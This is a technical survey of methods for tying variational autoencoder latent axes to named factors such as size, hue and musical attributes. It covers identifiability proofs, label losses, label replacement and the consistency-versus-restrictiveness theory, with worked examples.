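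Even the means can vary widely without lowering the accuracy. At a log-variance of −4, the classifier assigns every mean above about 0.29 to "red". An encoder that placed small red shapes at 0.5 and large red shapes at 1.1 would still score perfectly on colour, even though the axis would also separate the shapes by size. The KL penalty discourages this arrangement, but one cannot tell from the accuracy whether it has occurred.

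Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in a follow-up study, *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*. They report accuracies of at least 98% on the development set, but note that the size axis in that training run also seems to encode some colour information.

In other designs, a model can be accurate even when its latent dimensions mix factors much more strongly. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, built a model called CLAP, which combines two VAEs that share a decoder. One predicts labels from images, and the other uses a prior that depends on the label. When they trained only the predictive part, its code still contained everything needed to predict the labels, but changing one axis altered several factors.

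### Hue on a straight axis

Hue raises a different problem because it forms a circle, running from red through yellow, green, blue and violet back to red, while a latent axis is a line. A continuous encoder must therefore give some different hues the same value. An encoder can avoid this only by cutting the circle somewhere, which places nearly identical hues far apart.

Shaikh and colleagues trained a second model, without leftover axes, on shapes in seven colours. Its colour axis ran from blue through indigo, violet, red, orange and yellow to green, which is the order of the rainbow, starting at blue and wrapping from violet back to red. The labels specify no order and the means start at random values, so the order must come from how the networks handle gradual changes in the images.

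The cut falls in the widest gap in the training hues. On a scale where the full circle is 1, green ends at 0.37 and blue begins at 0.55. In the three-colour model, the cut lies between blue and red, again the widest gap. Because the data contain no hues in these gaps, the classifier never receives an image at the cut. If the hues covered the whole circle, some images would have to lie at the cut.

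Shaikh and colleagues remark informally that other runs usually kept the rainbow order but had different colours at the two ends. This suggests that the cut in the hue circle moves between runs, although a mirrored axis would also swap the ends. Distances along the axis are therefore an unreliable measure of differences in hue. Similar hues on either side of the cut have very different values, and retraining the model may change which hues are affected.

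Shaikh and colleagues expect that representing colour properly will take more than one axis. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence from photographs. In that study, a VAE with three latent channels used one for brightness and two for colour, roughly red–green and blue–yellow. Hue is then a direction in the plane of the two colour channels, so it can vary around the full circle without a break. In the larger VAEs used by image generators, colour was spread over several correlated channels, and large changes to a channel also altered edges and textures.

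Tull and colleagues tried a curved space instead, representing colour by the state of a simulated qubit, whose possible states form the surface of a sphere. In one of three trained models, red, orange and yellow lay neatly along a circle, but Tull and colleagues describe that example as cherry-picked.

### What the identifiability proofs guarantee

Unlabelled data alone cannot determine the right axes. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that a prior which depends on an observed label can, under certain conditions. Their model is called the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. The label can be a class, a time index or another measurement made alongside the data. The proof makes four main assumptions:

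- Different codes produce different noise-free data, and any noise is independent of the code.
- Once the label is fixed, the axes are independent, and each follows a distribution from a family that includes the Gaussian.
- The distributions change with the label in enough different ways. With $n$ axes and $k$ adjustable statistics per axis, this takes at least $nk+1$ distinct label values.
- Training finds the best possible solution with unlimited data, and the encoder can represent the true posterior.

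A Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on the label has $k = 2$, so four axes need at least nine label values. The coloured-shapes data have 81 combinations of words, but each axis has its own set of words, and each set must supply two independent changes. That takes at least three words, which is exactly how many each axis has. The condition would fail if each axis had only "present" and "absent".

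If the assumptions hold, $k$ is at least 2 and a mild smoothness condition is met, the learned axes match the true ones except for their order and a separate transformation of each axis. For Gaussians, that transformation can only shift, stretch or flip the axis. A value of 0.83 for "red" therefore has no meaning outside the trained model that produced it.

The guarantee is weaker if the labels change only the means of the Gaussians. If size $s$ and hue $h$ both have variance 1 under every label, the mixed coordinates $u = (s+h)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (s-h)/\sqrt2$ still fit the data equally well, as they did without labels. If another label changes the variances of $s$ and $h$ to 2 and 4, the covariance of $u$ and $v$ under that label becomes

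$$\tfrac12(2-4) = -1$$

The prior requires independent axes, so it now rules out this mixture.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) studies a related model in which a label selects an exponential distribution on each latent dimension. To prove that single units in a network align with single dimensions, it also assumes that activations cannot be negative, that their variance within each class is fixed, and that small activations are preferred.

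The Conceptual VAE is designed so that only colour words affect the prior on the colour axis and only size words affect the prior on the size axis. The iVAE proof doesn't use this restriction, which fixes the order of the axes. The restriction also excludes $u$ and $v$ when only the means change, because the mean of $u$ would depend on both words. This argument requires size and colour to vary separately in the training labels. If every large shape were red, the labels would not be enough to separate the two.

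Even the coloured shapes do not fully meet the proof's assumptions. For each size word, the software draws sizes evenly from a range, and the ranges for "small", "medium" and "large" do not overlap. No rescaling of size can turn these ranges into three Gaussians, because Gaussians always overlap. The proof also requires the label to affect every axis, but it does not affect leftover axes whose prior stays the same for every label.

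Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial data that satisfied their assumptions. With five sources and 40 label values, the correlation between true and recovered sources averaged above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources. In another test, the average of one source was enough to identify the label. An earlier method that learns by predicting the label reached high accuracy on these data without separating the sources, but iVAE still recovered them. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error and withdrew their claim that the proof covers discrete data.

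Taeb and colleagues extend the guarantee to models that also have axes irrelevant to prediction. In their prior, the distribution of the predictive axes depends on the label, while the other axes follow a standard Gaussian. They prove that the predictive axes are recovered up to order and scale if some change of label multiplies the variance of each one by a different factor, none equal to 1. The variances of the other axes do not change with the label, so a predictive axis with a factor of 1 could mix with them.

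This theorem does not determine what each axis should be called. The labels in CLAP's medical example are 14 diseases, and a person has to look at how the decoded X-rays change along an axis before calling it "heart shape" or "lung shape". CLAP and a competing VAE predicted the diseases about equally well, with accuracies of 0.903 and 0.898. Changing one axis in CLAP altered mainly the heart or the lungs, while changing one in the competing VAE altered both together. Nobody knows the true factors in these images, so the experiment cannot confirm that the names are right.

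*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) drops the label-dependent prior and uses a direct loss to tie the code to known quantities. It argues that this removes the remaining uncertainty about order and scale.

### New combinations and related words

Because each word has its own Gaussian, the Conceptual VAE can form a prior for a combination that never appeared in training. Shaikh and colleagues suggest testing whether a model that has seen only red squares and blue circles can recognise a red circle, but they did not run this test.

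Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, provide a way to analyse the question. They compare the log-density of the code under each label with its log-density under a reference label. In the Conceptual VAE, the densities of the separate words multiply, so with "blue square" as the reference,

$$\log\frac{p(z|\text{red circle})}{p(z|\text{blue square})} = \log\frac{p(z|\text{red square})}{p(z|\text{blue square})} + \log\frac{p(z|\text{blue circle})}{p(z|\text{blue square})}$$

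The right-hand side contains only red squares, blue circles and blue squares. Under Yi and colleagues' criterion, two models of this kind that fit those three combinations perfectly must also match on red circles. The proposed test leaves out blue squares, so this argument would not apply to it. A perfect fit is also an idealisation, and a trained encoder might still misplace a red circle because it has never processed one.

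The same multiplication prevents the model from representing words that link two quantities. Tull and colleagues invented the word "twike" for anything that is either a red circle or a blue square. A single Gaussian on the colour axis and another on the shape axis cannot express it, because any pair that accepts both red circles and blue squares also accepts red squares and blue circles. They leave open whether the Conceptual VAE could be adapted to learn such words. The iVAE prior has a similar restriction. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that it cannot capture dependencies between axes once the label is fixed. For example, a prior selected by the name of a fruit variety has to treat size and colour as independent, even if larger fruit of that variety tends to be redder.

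## Tying an axis to labels with an extra loss

The Conceptual VAE uses its labels in the prior. Anchoring instead adds a term to the loss that pushes a chosen axis to follow a chosen quantity. Labels can be words or measured numbers, and most images don't need a label. Training is then semi-supervised, with every image contributing to the ordinary VAE loss but only labelled images contributing to the extra term.

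### Pulling the mean towards the label

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, scale every label to lie between 0 and 1. They squash the encoder's mean $\mu$ into the same range with the logistic function $\sigma(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, which has nothing to do with the standard deviation $\sigma$ used earlier. For an image with label $y$, the extra term is the cross-entropy between the two:

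$$\text{label loss} = -\big[\,y\ln\sigma(\mu) + (1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(\mu))\,\big]$$

Cross-entropy usually compares a predicted probability with a yes-or-no label. It also works for a label such as 0.9, because it is lowest when $\sigma(\mu)$ equals the label. The objective printed in the paper has a sign error that would make training increase this loss. Each factor gets its own axis, and any other axes have no label term.

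Locatello and colleagues also tried the squared difference between $\sigma(\mu)$ and $y$, which worked significantly worse. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is the difference in the slopes of the two losses. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to $\mu$ is $\sigma(\mu) - y$. The squared loss multiplies this by $2\sigma(\mu)(1-\sigma(\mu))$, which is never more than one half and approaches zero as $\sigma(\mu)$ approaches 0 or 1. If the encoder places a small shape far out at the "large" end of the axis, the squared loss barely moves it.

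### How the KL penalty compresses the scale

The label loss pulls the mean towards its target while the KL penalty pulls it towards zero. To see the result, leave reconstruction out and suppose that every image has a label. The part of the KL penalty that depends on the mean is $\tfrac12\mu^2$, with slope $\mu$. If the label loss has weight $w$, the two pulls balance when

$$\mu + w\,(\sigma(\mu) - y) = 0$$

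For a target of 0.9 and equal weights, this becomes $\mu + \sigma(\mu) = 0.9$, which gives $\mu \approx 0.32$. The axis therefore reads $\sigma(\mu) \approx 0.58$ instead of 0.9. Multiplying the label weight by ten raises the reading only to about 0.78.

| Label | Reading at weight 1 | Reading at weight 10 | Reading at weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
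| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The readings keep the shapes in order of size at every weight, but the scale is compressed towards the middle. When the label weight equals the KL weight, sizes from 0 to 1 give readings from 0.40 to 0.60. Someone who took a reading of 0.58 as a size in the original units would mistake a very large shape for one slightly above average. Only the ratio of the label weight to the KL weight, $\beta$, matters here, so raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 cancels a tenfold increase in the label weight.

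In a real model, the reconstruction term also affects the means. If size affects the pixels, the decoder reconstructs images better when the means for different sizes are well separated, which counteracts the compression. The table therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not how strong it would be in a trained network. Fitting a curve from readings to labels on some labelled images would restore the units, provided the reading depends only on size.

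Compression matters more for the decoder, which receives a random sample instead of the mean. Without reconstruction, the KL penalty sets the standard deviation to 1. If the label loss and the KL penalty have equal weights, the means for the smallest and largest shapes are −0.40 and 0.40, so their samples overlap heavily. If sizes are spread evenly, a sample carries less than 0.03 nats about size, while telling three equally common sizes apart takes 1.1 nats. The means still rank every shape correctly. The reconstruction term normally narrows the Gaussian, but it may not do so if another axis already supplies the size, in which case the labelled axis would measure size without controlling the size of the decoded shape.

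### Giving the decoder the true label

Label replacement trains the decoder directly. On a labelled image, the decoder receives the true label in place of the value from the encoder, together with the leftover part of the code. Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models*, use this approach. When the named quantity $y$ and the leftover code $z$ have independent priors, their loss for a labelled image is

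$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x,y)}\big[-\log p(x|y,z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \log p(y) - \alpha\log q(y|x)$$

The reconstruction term trains the decoder to generate images with that label. The last term trains the encoder to predict the label. It is the only term containing the encoder's prediction $q(y|x)$, so with $\alpha = 0$, labelled images would not train this prediction. For an unlabelled image, the model samples $y$ from the encoder as usual.

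Siddharth and colleagues applied their method to categories, such as which digit an image shows, and to a continuous quantity, the direction of the light in photographs of faces. For the faces, they labelled six photographs of each of 38 people. In their digit experiments, giving scarce labelled images extra weight improved predictions on new images, but too much weight caused overfitting.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, add label replacement to the method of Locatello and colleagues, whose label loss guides only the encoder. They start from the joint likelihood of image and label, which factors in two ways:

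$$\log p(x,y) = \lambda\log\big[p(y|x)\,p(x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\log\big[p(x|y)\,p(y)\big]$$

The $p(y|x)$ part becomes a label loss on the encoder, and the $p(x|y)$ part becomes label replacement at the decoder. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves only the label loss, and setting it to 0 leaves only replacement. Each training step uses one batch from the whole dataset and another from the labelled images. With labels for 1% to 2.5% of the images, combining the two separated the factors better than the label loss alone in most comparisons.

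Their label loss is the squared distance between the label and the mean, without squashing. If only the KL penalty opposed this loss, a weight of 1 would give a mean of 0.6 for a label of 0.9, and every other label would shrink by the same factor of two thirds. Label replacement should counteract this, because a decoder that has learned the true scale will draw the shape too small when it receives 0.6, and the reconstruction error then pushes the encoder back towards 0.9.

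That correction depends on the decoder using the named axis. The leftover code comes from the same image as the label, so any information about size it contains will match the label during training. The decoder can then use that information and ignore the label, as in the face-editing model of Lample and colleagues.

### Asking only for the right order

Some labels are trustworthy as rankings but not as numbers. Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, designed a model, called AR-VAE, whose extra loss uses only the order. For every pair of examples $i$ and $j$ in a training batch, the loss compares the difference in their latent values with the sign of the difference in their labels $a$:

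$$\text{order loss} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\Big|\tanh\big(\delta(z_i - z_j)\big) - \operatorname{sgn}(a_i - a_j)\Big|$$

The sign is 1 if example $i$ has the larger label, −1 if it has the smaller one and 0 if the labels are equal. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the latent difference into the range from −1 to 1. If $\delta = 1$ and the larger shape lies 0.5 above the smaller one, the pair is in the right order but still has a loss of 0.54. A gap of 2 reduces the loss to 0.04. With $\delta = 10$, a gap of 0.2 gives the same loss, so a larger $\delta$ requires less spread between latent values and conflicts less with the KL penalty.

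This loss does not use units. If three shapes have sizes 1, 2 and 10, it treats the step from 1 to 2 the same as the step from 2 to 10. Ties still provide a useful constraint, because when two shapes have the same size, the loss pushes their latent values together even if their colours differ, which favours a consistent encoder. However, exact ties are rare for finely measured quantities.

The loss also needs pairs of labelled examples. If 1% of the images have labels, only about 13% of random batches of 64 contain a pair. Pati and Lerch avoid this problem because they use software to calculate labels for every example, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit or the number of notes in a bar of music.

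AR-VAE made attributes much easier to predict from a single axis than a beta-VAE did. The gap between the best axis and the second-best improved less, which Pati and Lerch take as a sign that other axes also carried the attributes. Correlated attributes were harder to separate. In folk melodies, rhythmic complexity and the number of notes had a correlation of about 0.89. The score for predicting rhythmic complexity from one axis was 0.83, compared with about 0.99 for the other attributes, and moving along that axis did not steadily increase rhythmic complexity. Pati and Lerch suggest training a separate model for each strongly correlated attribute when users need to control them independently. The same problem could affect *Attri-VAE*, which uses the same loss to tie axes to volume and maximum diameter.

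### Moving the prior to the label

The conflict with the KL penalty disappears if the prior itself is centred on the label. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, do this in a model called Aux-VAE. The known quantities, which they call auxiliary variables, could be the radius and brightness of a galaxy in a telescope image. For a known quantity with value $u$, the prior on its axis is a Gaussian with mean $u$ and variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The leftover axes keep the standard Gaussian. If the encoder returns mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the KL penalty on the named axis is

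$$\tfrac12\big[\,n(\mu-u)^2 + nv - \ln(nv) - 1\,\big]$$

With 10,000 examples, missing the label by 0.1 adds 50 nats to the penalty, which keeps the axis close to its original units. The penalty also pulls the encoder's standard deviation towards 0.01, even for a blurred image whose true radius is uncertain. A more realistic standard deviation of 0.05 would add about 10 nats. The variance on a named axis is therefore no longer a good guide to uncertainty. Because the prior depends on $n$, a larger dataset also ties the axis more tightly to the labels.

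Ganguli and colleagues add penalties based on correlations between the labels and the encoder's means. In the simplest version, with a bar marking an average over axes, they are

$$\lambda_1\sum_j\Big(1 - \big|\mathrm{corr}(u_j,\mu_j)\big| + \overline{\big|\mathrm{corr}(u_j,\mu_{\text{other named}})\big|}\Big) + \lambda_2\,\overline{\big|\mathrm{corr}(u,\mu_{\text{leftover}})\big|}$$

To detect some curved relationships, the full version repeats the comparison for powers of the labels and means. Unlike the label losses above, the $\lambda_2$ term directly discourages leftover axes from carrying the named quantities.

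These penalties can still miss a copy of the attribute, because they compare one label with one axis at a time. Suppose one leftover axis is positive for half of all faces, regardless of glasses. A second axis has the same sign as the first for faces with glasses and the opposite sign for faces without them. Neither axis alone correlates with glasses, but anyone who compares their signs can tell exactly which faces have them. Ganguli and colleagues plan to replace the correlations with measures of mutual information.

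Another problem is that the $\lambda_1$ term penalises accurate axes when the quantities themselves are correlated. If width and height have a correlation of 0.8, perfectly accurate axes for them will have the same correlation. Aux-VAE also needs the values of the known quantities for every training image. Its information is "limited" because some quantities have no labels at all, not because few images have labels.

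### Restricting what each axis can reach

In a table of data, the designer may know which columns measure which quantity. A questionnaire might have six questions about anxiety and six about trust. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Equation–VAE*, build this knowledge into the networks of a model called SE-VAE, which needs no labels for anxiety or trust. Each group of columns $x_k$ has its own latent code $z_k$ and its own decoder. One further code, $z_m$, holds influences shared by all groups, such as a habit of agreeing with every question:

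$$p(x|z) = \prod_k p(x_k \,|\, z_k, z_m)$$

Changing the anxiety code cannot alter the answers about trust, because no connection leads from that code to those answers. The design therefore guarantees restrictiveness, at least with respect to the other groups of questions. The anxiety code may still lack consistency, because $z_m$ feeds every decoder and can also change the answers about anxiety.

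The encoders are less separate than the decoders because each receives a summary of the whole table along with its own group of answers. The anxiety code can therefore still carry information about trust. Zhang and colleagues add penalties that discourage dependence between the codes, but the shared summary undermines their claim that the codes are independent by design.

To limit what $z_m$ encodes about each group, a second set of decoders tries to rebuild each group from $z_m$ alone, and training is supposed to penalise the encoder when they succeed. The printed formula adds their error to the loss, so if the encoder also minimised this loss, it would be rewarded for their success. The error term needs the opposite sign for the encoder to have the intended effect.

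Without labels, the direction and scale of each axis are arbitrary, so a high value on the anxiety axis could mean low anxiety. The name is also accurate only if the designer grouped the questions correctly.

### What the losses leave free

Each approach acts directly on only part of the model. In the table, "free" means that only the ordinary VAE loss constrains that part.

| Approach | Encoder mean | Encoder variance | Leftover axes | Decoder |
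|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or squared label loss | pulled towards the label | free | free | free |
| Label replacement alone | free | free | free | learns from true labels |
| Ordering loss | order only | affected if it uses samples | free | free |
| Aux-VAE | pulled towards the label | pulled towards $1/n$ | correlations penalised | free |
| SE-VAE | free | free | shared code penalised | each code reaches only its own columns |

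In *Is Disentanglement enough?*, Pati and Lerch (2021) trained VAEs on simple two-bar melodies with nine known attributes and compared three label losses. One attached a linear classifier to each named axis, another used cross-entropy, and the third was their own ordering loss. All three gave reconstruction accuracies above 90%, and the encoders clearly separated the attribute values along the named axes.

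The decoders behaved very differently. With the ordering loss, moving along the axis for musical scale did not change the scale at all in the plotted example. With the classifier, moving along a rhythm axis changed the rhythm, but only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms appeared, and not in the encoder's order. Pati and Lerch also decoded 10,000 random codes from each type of model. On average, 54% of the resulting melodies had valid attribute values with cross-entropy, 45% with the classifier and 24% with the ordering loss. They call the regions that produce invalid melodies "holes".

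The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordering loss, which Pati and Lerch designed for continuous quantities. Here it had to rank major, harmonic minor and blues scales as 0, ½ and 1, an order with no musical meaning. But cross-entropy used the same numbers, and Pati and Lerch could not explain why it did better.

Newer music models that use no label losses also have mismatches between name and content. In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) found inconsistencies between what parts of the code were meant to represent and what they encoded.

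### Anchoring a colour with very few labels

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tests control more directly by removing an anchored concept and comparing the damage with a prediction. The model is a plain autoencoder rather than a VAE, so it has no sampling and no KL penalty to pull the codes towards zero. Instead, the network rescales every code $z$ to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere in four or five dimensions.

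The task is to rebuild a colour from its red, green and blue values. For colours labelled "red", an extra loss pulls the code towards a fixed direction $v$, here the positive end of the first axis:

$$\text{anchor loss} = 1 - z\cdot v$$

This term is zero when the code points exactly along $v$. Another term applies to all colours and keeps codes from bunching together. It averages $(z_i \cdot z_j)^{100}$ over pairs in a batch. A pair adds much to this average only if its two codes point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions.

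The labels are sparse and noisy. Pure red receives its label 8% of the times it appears, and colours less similar to pure red receive it more rarely. Each training run used about 83 labels among 96,064 examples, or 0.09%. However, the examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times and pure red received around 15 labels. When Fraser and Wielopolski (2026) published the paper in workshop proceedings, they added "in our setting" to the claim about labels.

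They removed red in two ways. *Suppression* leaves the network unchanged and subtracts the part of a code that points towards red. Pure red then has a code close to zero, and the decoder has to fall back on its built-in biases. If these produce middle grey, the mean squared error for red should be

$$\tfrac13\big[(1-0.5)^2 + (0-0.5)^2 + (0-0.5)^2\big] = 0.25$$

*Deletion* sets all weights into and out of the red axis to zero and rescales the remaining code to length 1. If deletion turns red into a random colour, the expected error is ⅓.

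| Model | Intervention | Predicted error for red | Measured error for red | Measured error for cyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red anchored | suppression | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Red anchored | deletion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Red anchored, other colours repelled | suppression | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Red anchored, other colours repelled | deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Errors for lime, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00 throughout. In the first model, deleting the red axis also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because the network had placed cyan at the negative end of the same axis. Suppression acts only on codes with a positive red component, so it left cyan intact. To fix deletion, Fraser and Wielopolski added label-free terms that push all colours off the red axis and away from its negative end. These terms clear the axis early in training, and the anchor then pulls red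 onto it.

The predictions are close, but the match for deletion does not show that the replacement was random, because turning red into black, yellow or magenta also gives an error of exactly ⅓. A better test of the geometry is how the error varies across colours. For suppression, Fraser and Wielopolski derived in advance that the error should grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red. This relation explained 95% of the variation on average over 60 training runs, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For deletion, the error followed the cube of the similarity, which they explained only after seeing it. This fit was less dependable, explaining 86% of the variation on average with a standard deviation of 15 points. The errors in the table come from models selected for high selectivity.

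Deletion also tests for hidden copies of red. If another axis had carried a usable copy, the decoder could still have drawn red. Traces may still remain. Fraser and Wielopolski note that the removed colour could leave unusually short codes before rescaling, which someone inspecting the encoder might notice.

The method extends to quantities that need more than one axis. In another experiment, labels confined vivid colours to the plane of two axes, where the hues formed a circle. Deleting both axes damaged every hue tested but left black, grey and white intact.

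To get these results, Fraser and Wielopolski had to adjust the schedule of loss weights by hand while watching the codes move during training, because they found no fixed weights that worked well. This is practical with three input numbers and a known measure of similarity to red. They have not yet tried the method on language models, where similarity between concepts is harder to define.

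## What labels for one quantity guarantee and what they leave open

Shu and colleagues showed what size labels guarantee when training succeeds completely and the size axis agrees with the label on every image. The labels guarantee consistency, which means that no other axis can change the drawn size, but they do not guarantee restrictiveness, so moving the size axis may still change the colour or position.

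### Labels as a distribution to match

An unsupervised generative model only has to match the distribution of images, while in this theory a supervised one has to match the joint distribution of images and whatever extra information people supplied. Let $S$ be the true factors, $g^*$ the process that turns them into an image, $Z$ the model's latent values, and $g$ its decoder. The subscript $I$ marks the named quantity, $\setminus I$ marks everything else, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as".

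| Supervision | What people supply | What the model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | an image and its size | $(g^*(S),\, S_I) \overset{d}{=} (g(Z),\, Z_I)$ |
| Matched pairs | two images that share a size, with everything else redrawn | $(g^*(S_I,S_{\setminus I}),\, g^*(S_I,S'_{\setminus I})) \overset{d}{=} (g(Z_I,Z_{\setminus I}),\, g(Z_I,Z'_{\setminus I}))$ |
| Ranked pairs | two images and which shape is larger | both images, plus the order of $Z_I$ and $Z'_I$ |

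Matched pairs help when a quantity is easier to recognise than to label. In an example from Shu and colleagues, collecting photographs of different people wearing the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses.

Formally, let $e^*$ be the oracle that reads the true factors off an image. The size axis is consistent if drawing the other axes twice for one value of the size axis gives the same size both times:

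$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,e^*_I(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_I(g(z_I, z'_{\setminus I}))\,\big\|^2 = 0$$

For restrictiveness, draw the other axes once and the size axis twice, and compare everything except size:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,e^*_{\setminus I}(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_{\setminus I}(g(z'_I, z_{\setminus I}))\,\big\|^2 = 0$$

### Why consistency follows

Theorem 1 states that a model which matches any of the three distributions is consistent for the named quantity, in both its decoder and its encoder. The proof for labels is short. In the real data, the oracle's reading of an image always equals its size label, so the average squared difference between them is zero. That average depends only on the joint distribution of images and labels, which the model reproduces. It must therefore be zero for the model too:

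$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,e^*_I(g(z)) - z_I\,\big\|^2 = 0$$

The decoded size equals the value on the size axis, regardless of the values on the other axes. With matched pairs, the two real images in each pair have the same size, so two decoded images with the same value on the size axis must also have the same size.

With ranked pairs, two codes with the same value on the size axis must decode to shapes of the same size. If one decoded to a larger shape, we could lower its size value slightly and raise the other's. Because the decoder is continuous, the first shape would still be larger, but its size value would now be smaller. Such pairs would occur with positive probability, and the data contain none.

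The guarantee covers both measurement and control, but only if the match is exact, which takes unlimited labels, and every factor can be recovered from the image. The theorem doesn't bound the error of a model trained with a hundred labels. The match also constrains the decoder, because it pairs each axis value with the image the decoder generates from it. A label loss on the encoder alone doesn't constrain the decoder this way, as Pati and Lerch's melody models showed.

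### A size axis that also moves the shape

None of the three kinds of supervision guarantees restrictiveness (Theorem 2). Shu and colleagues prove this with a counterexample built from a random angle and a random point on a disc. A version with Gaussians fits the usual VAE prior and is easy to work through by hand.

Let $s_1$ be the size of a shape, $s_2$ its horizontal position and $s_3$ its vertical position, all independent standard Gaussians. The encoder copies the size, but turns the position around the centre by an angle $k s_1$:

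$$z_1 = s_1$$
$$z_2 = s_2\cos(k s_1) - s_3\sin(k s_1)$$
$$z_3 = s_2\sin(k s_1) + s_3\cos(k s_1)$$

The decoder rotates the position back before drawing, so every image comes out right. Axis 1 exactly equals its label, and the distribution of codes exactly matches the prior. Among shapes of any one size, the positions follow a round Gaussian distribution, which stays the same under any rotation. The three axes are therefore independent standard Gaussians, just as they would be if the encoder had copied all three factors.

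In this example, only axis 1 changes, $k$ is 90 degrees per unit, and the starting code is (0, 1, 0), which decodes to a shape of average size, one unit to the right of the centre.

| Axis 1 | Axes 2 and 3 | Drawn size | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Moving axis 1 from 0 to 1 takes the factors from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The shape grows as expected, but it also swings from the right of the centre to below it. Someone who tested the axis on a shape at the exact centre would see it grow and stay in place.

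Size labels rule out the mixture of size and hue that unsupervised training cannot exclude, because neither mixed coordinate equals the size. They still allow any remixing of the other factors, including remixing that depends on size. Size-dependent remixing needs at least two unlabelled factors. If there is only one, and it is continuous and independent of size, a continuous invertible encoder with a fixed prior on that axis can flip or rescale the factor but cannot make the rescaling depend on size.

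Checking whether the leftover axes predict size would also miss the twist. Axes 2 and 3 are independent of size, so no classifier could recover size from them, yet changing only the true size changes both readings. Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) overlooked this distinction in *Right for the Right Latent Factors*. Their VAE combines matched pairs with two label losses, one that rewards predicting the named factor from its own axes and one that penalises predicting it from the rest. They claim that this guarantees restrictiveness even when some factors have no supervision, but their proof shows only that the remaining axes are independent of the factor, which is also true of the twisted encoder. Their experiments did include some images in which only the target factor changed. Those images could provide the missing constraint, although the loss as printed compares only pairs that share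 the target.

A similar gap remains in CLAP, Taeb and colleagues' model, whose guarantee covers only the factors that predict disease. If there are two or more other factors, such as traits of the patient or the scanner, the way CLAP encodes them could depend on a predictive factor without violating any of the model's assumptions. An axis that correctly measures heart shape might then also change how the scanner's traits appear in the decoded X-ray.

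### Which further data would close the gap

Shu and colleagues derive rules for combining guarantees:

- A group of axes is consistent exactly when all the remaining axes, taken together, are restrictive.
- If two groups are both consistent, so are their union and their overlap. The same holds for restrictiveness.
- If every axis is consistent, every axis is also restrictive, and the model is fully disentangled. The same holds if every axis is restrictive.

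By the first rule, size labels make the other axes restrictive as a group, so moving them cannot change the size. The labels don't guarantee that the size axis itself is restrictive or, equivalently, that all the other axes are consistent as a group.

Pairs of images in which only the size changes make the size axis restrictive. They rule out the twisted model, in which two codes that differ only on axis 1 decode to shapes in different places, because no pair in the data differs in position. Labels for all the other factors would also work. A third option uses the overlap rule and needs two sets of pairs, one in which only size and colour change and another in which only size and position change. Size is the only factor that changes in both sets, so together they make the size axis restrictive without anyone having to collect pairs in which size alone differs.

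Joining restrictive axes into a restrictive group also requires that any combination of factor values can be reached from any other by changing one group at a time, passing only through combinations that occur. This fails if all small shapes are blue and all large ones are red, because changing only size or only color gives a combination that never occurs.

Photographs always contain factors that nobody can label or hold fixed, such as the details of a background. Shu and colleagues treat these factors as a nuisance variable and weaken the definition of restrictiveness to allow for it. Supervision on every other factor then guarantees the weaker property. But this property allows the size axis to change the background as well as the size, so someone who edits photographs would still have to check the background.

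### What happened in 864 trained models

Shu and colleagues tested the theory by training 864 generative adversarial networks (GANs) on Shapes3D, a dataset of drawn scenes with six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object type and viewing angle. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce output that a second network, trained to compare it with real data, classifies as real. Most runs supervised one factor, using labels, pairs ranked by that factor, pairs that shared it or pairs that differed only in it. Another 96 runs tested the overlap rule.

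The supervised factor generally scored highest on the property that the theory predicted. One of the six overlap settings was an exception, which Shu and colleagues traced to a network setting that kept the GAN from matching the distribution. On several datasets, they also trained models on both kinds of pairs, and most of these models were consistent and restrictive for the factor.

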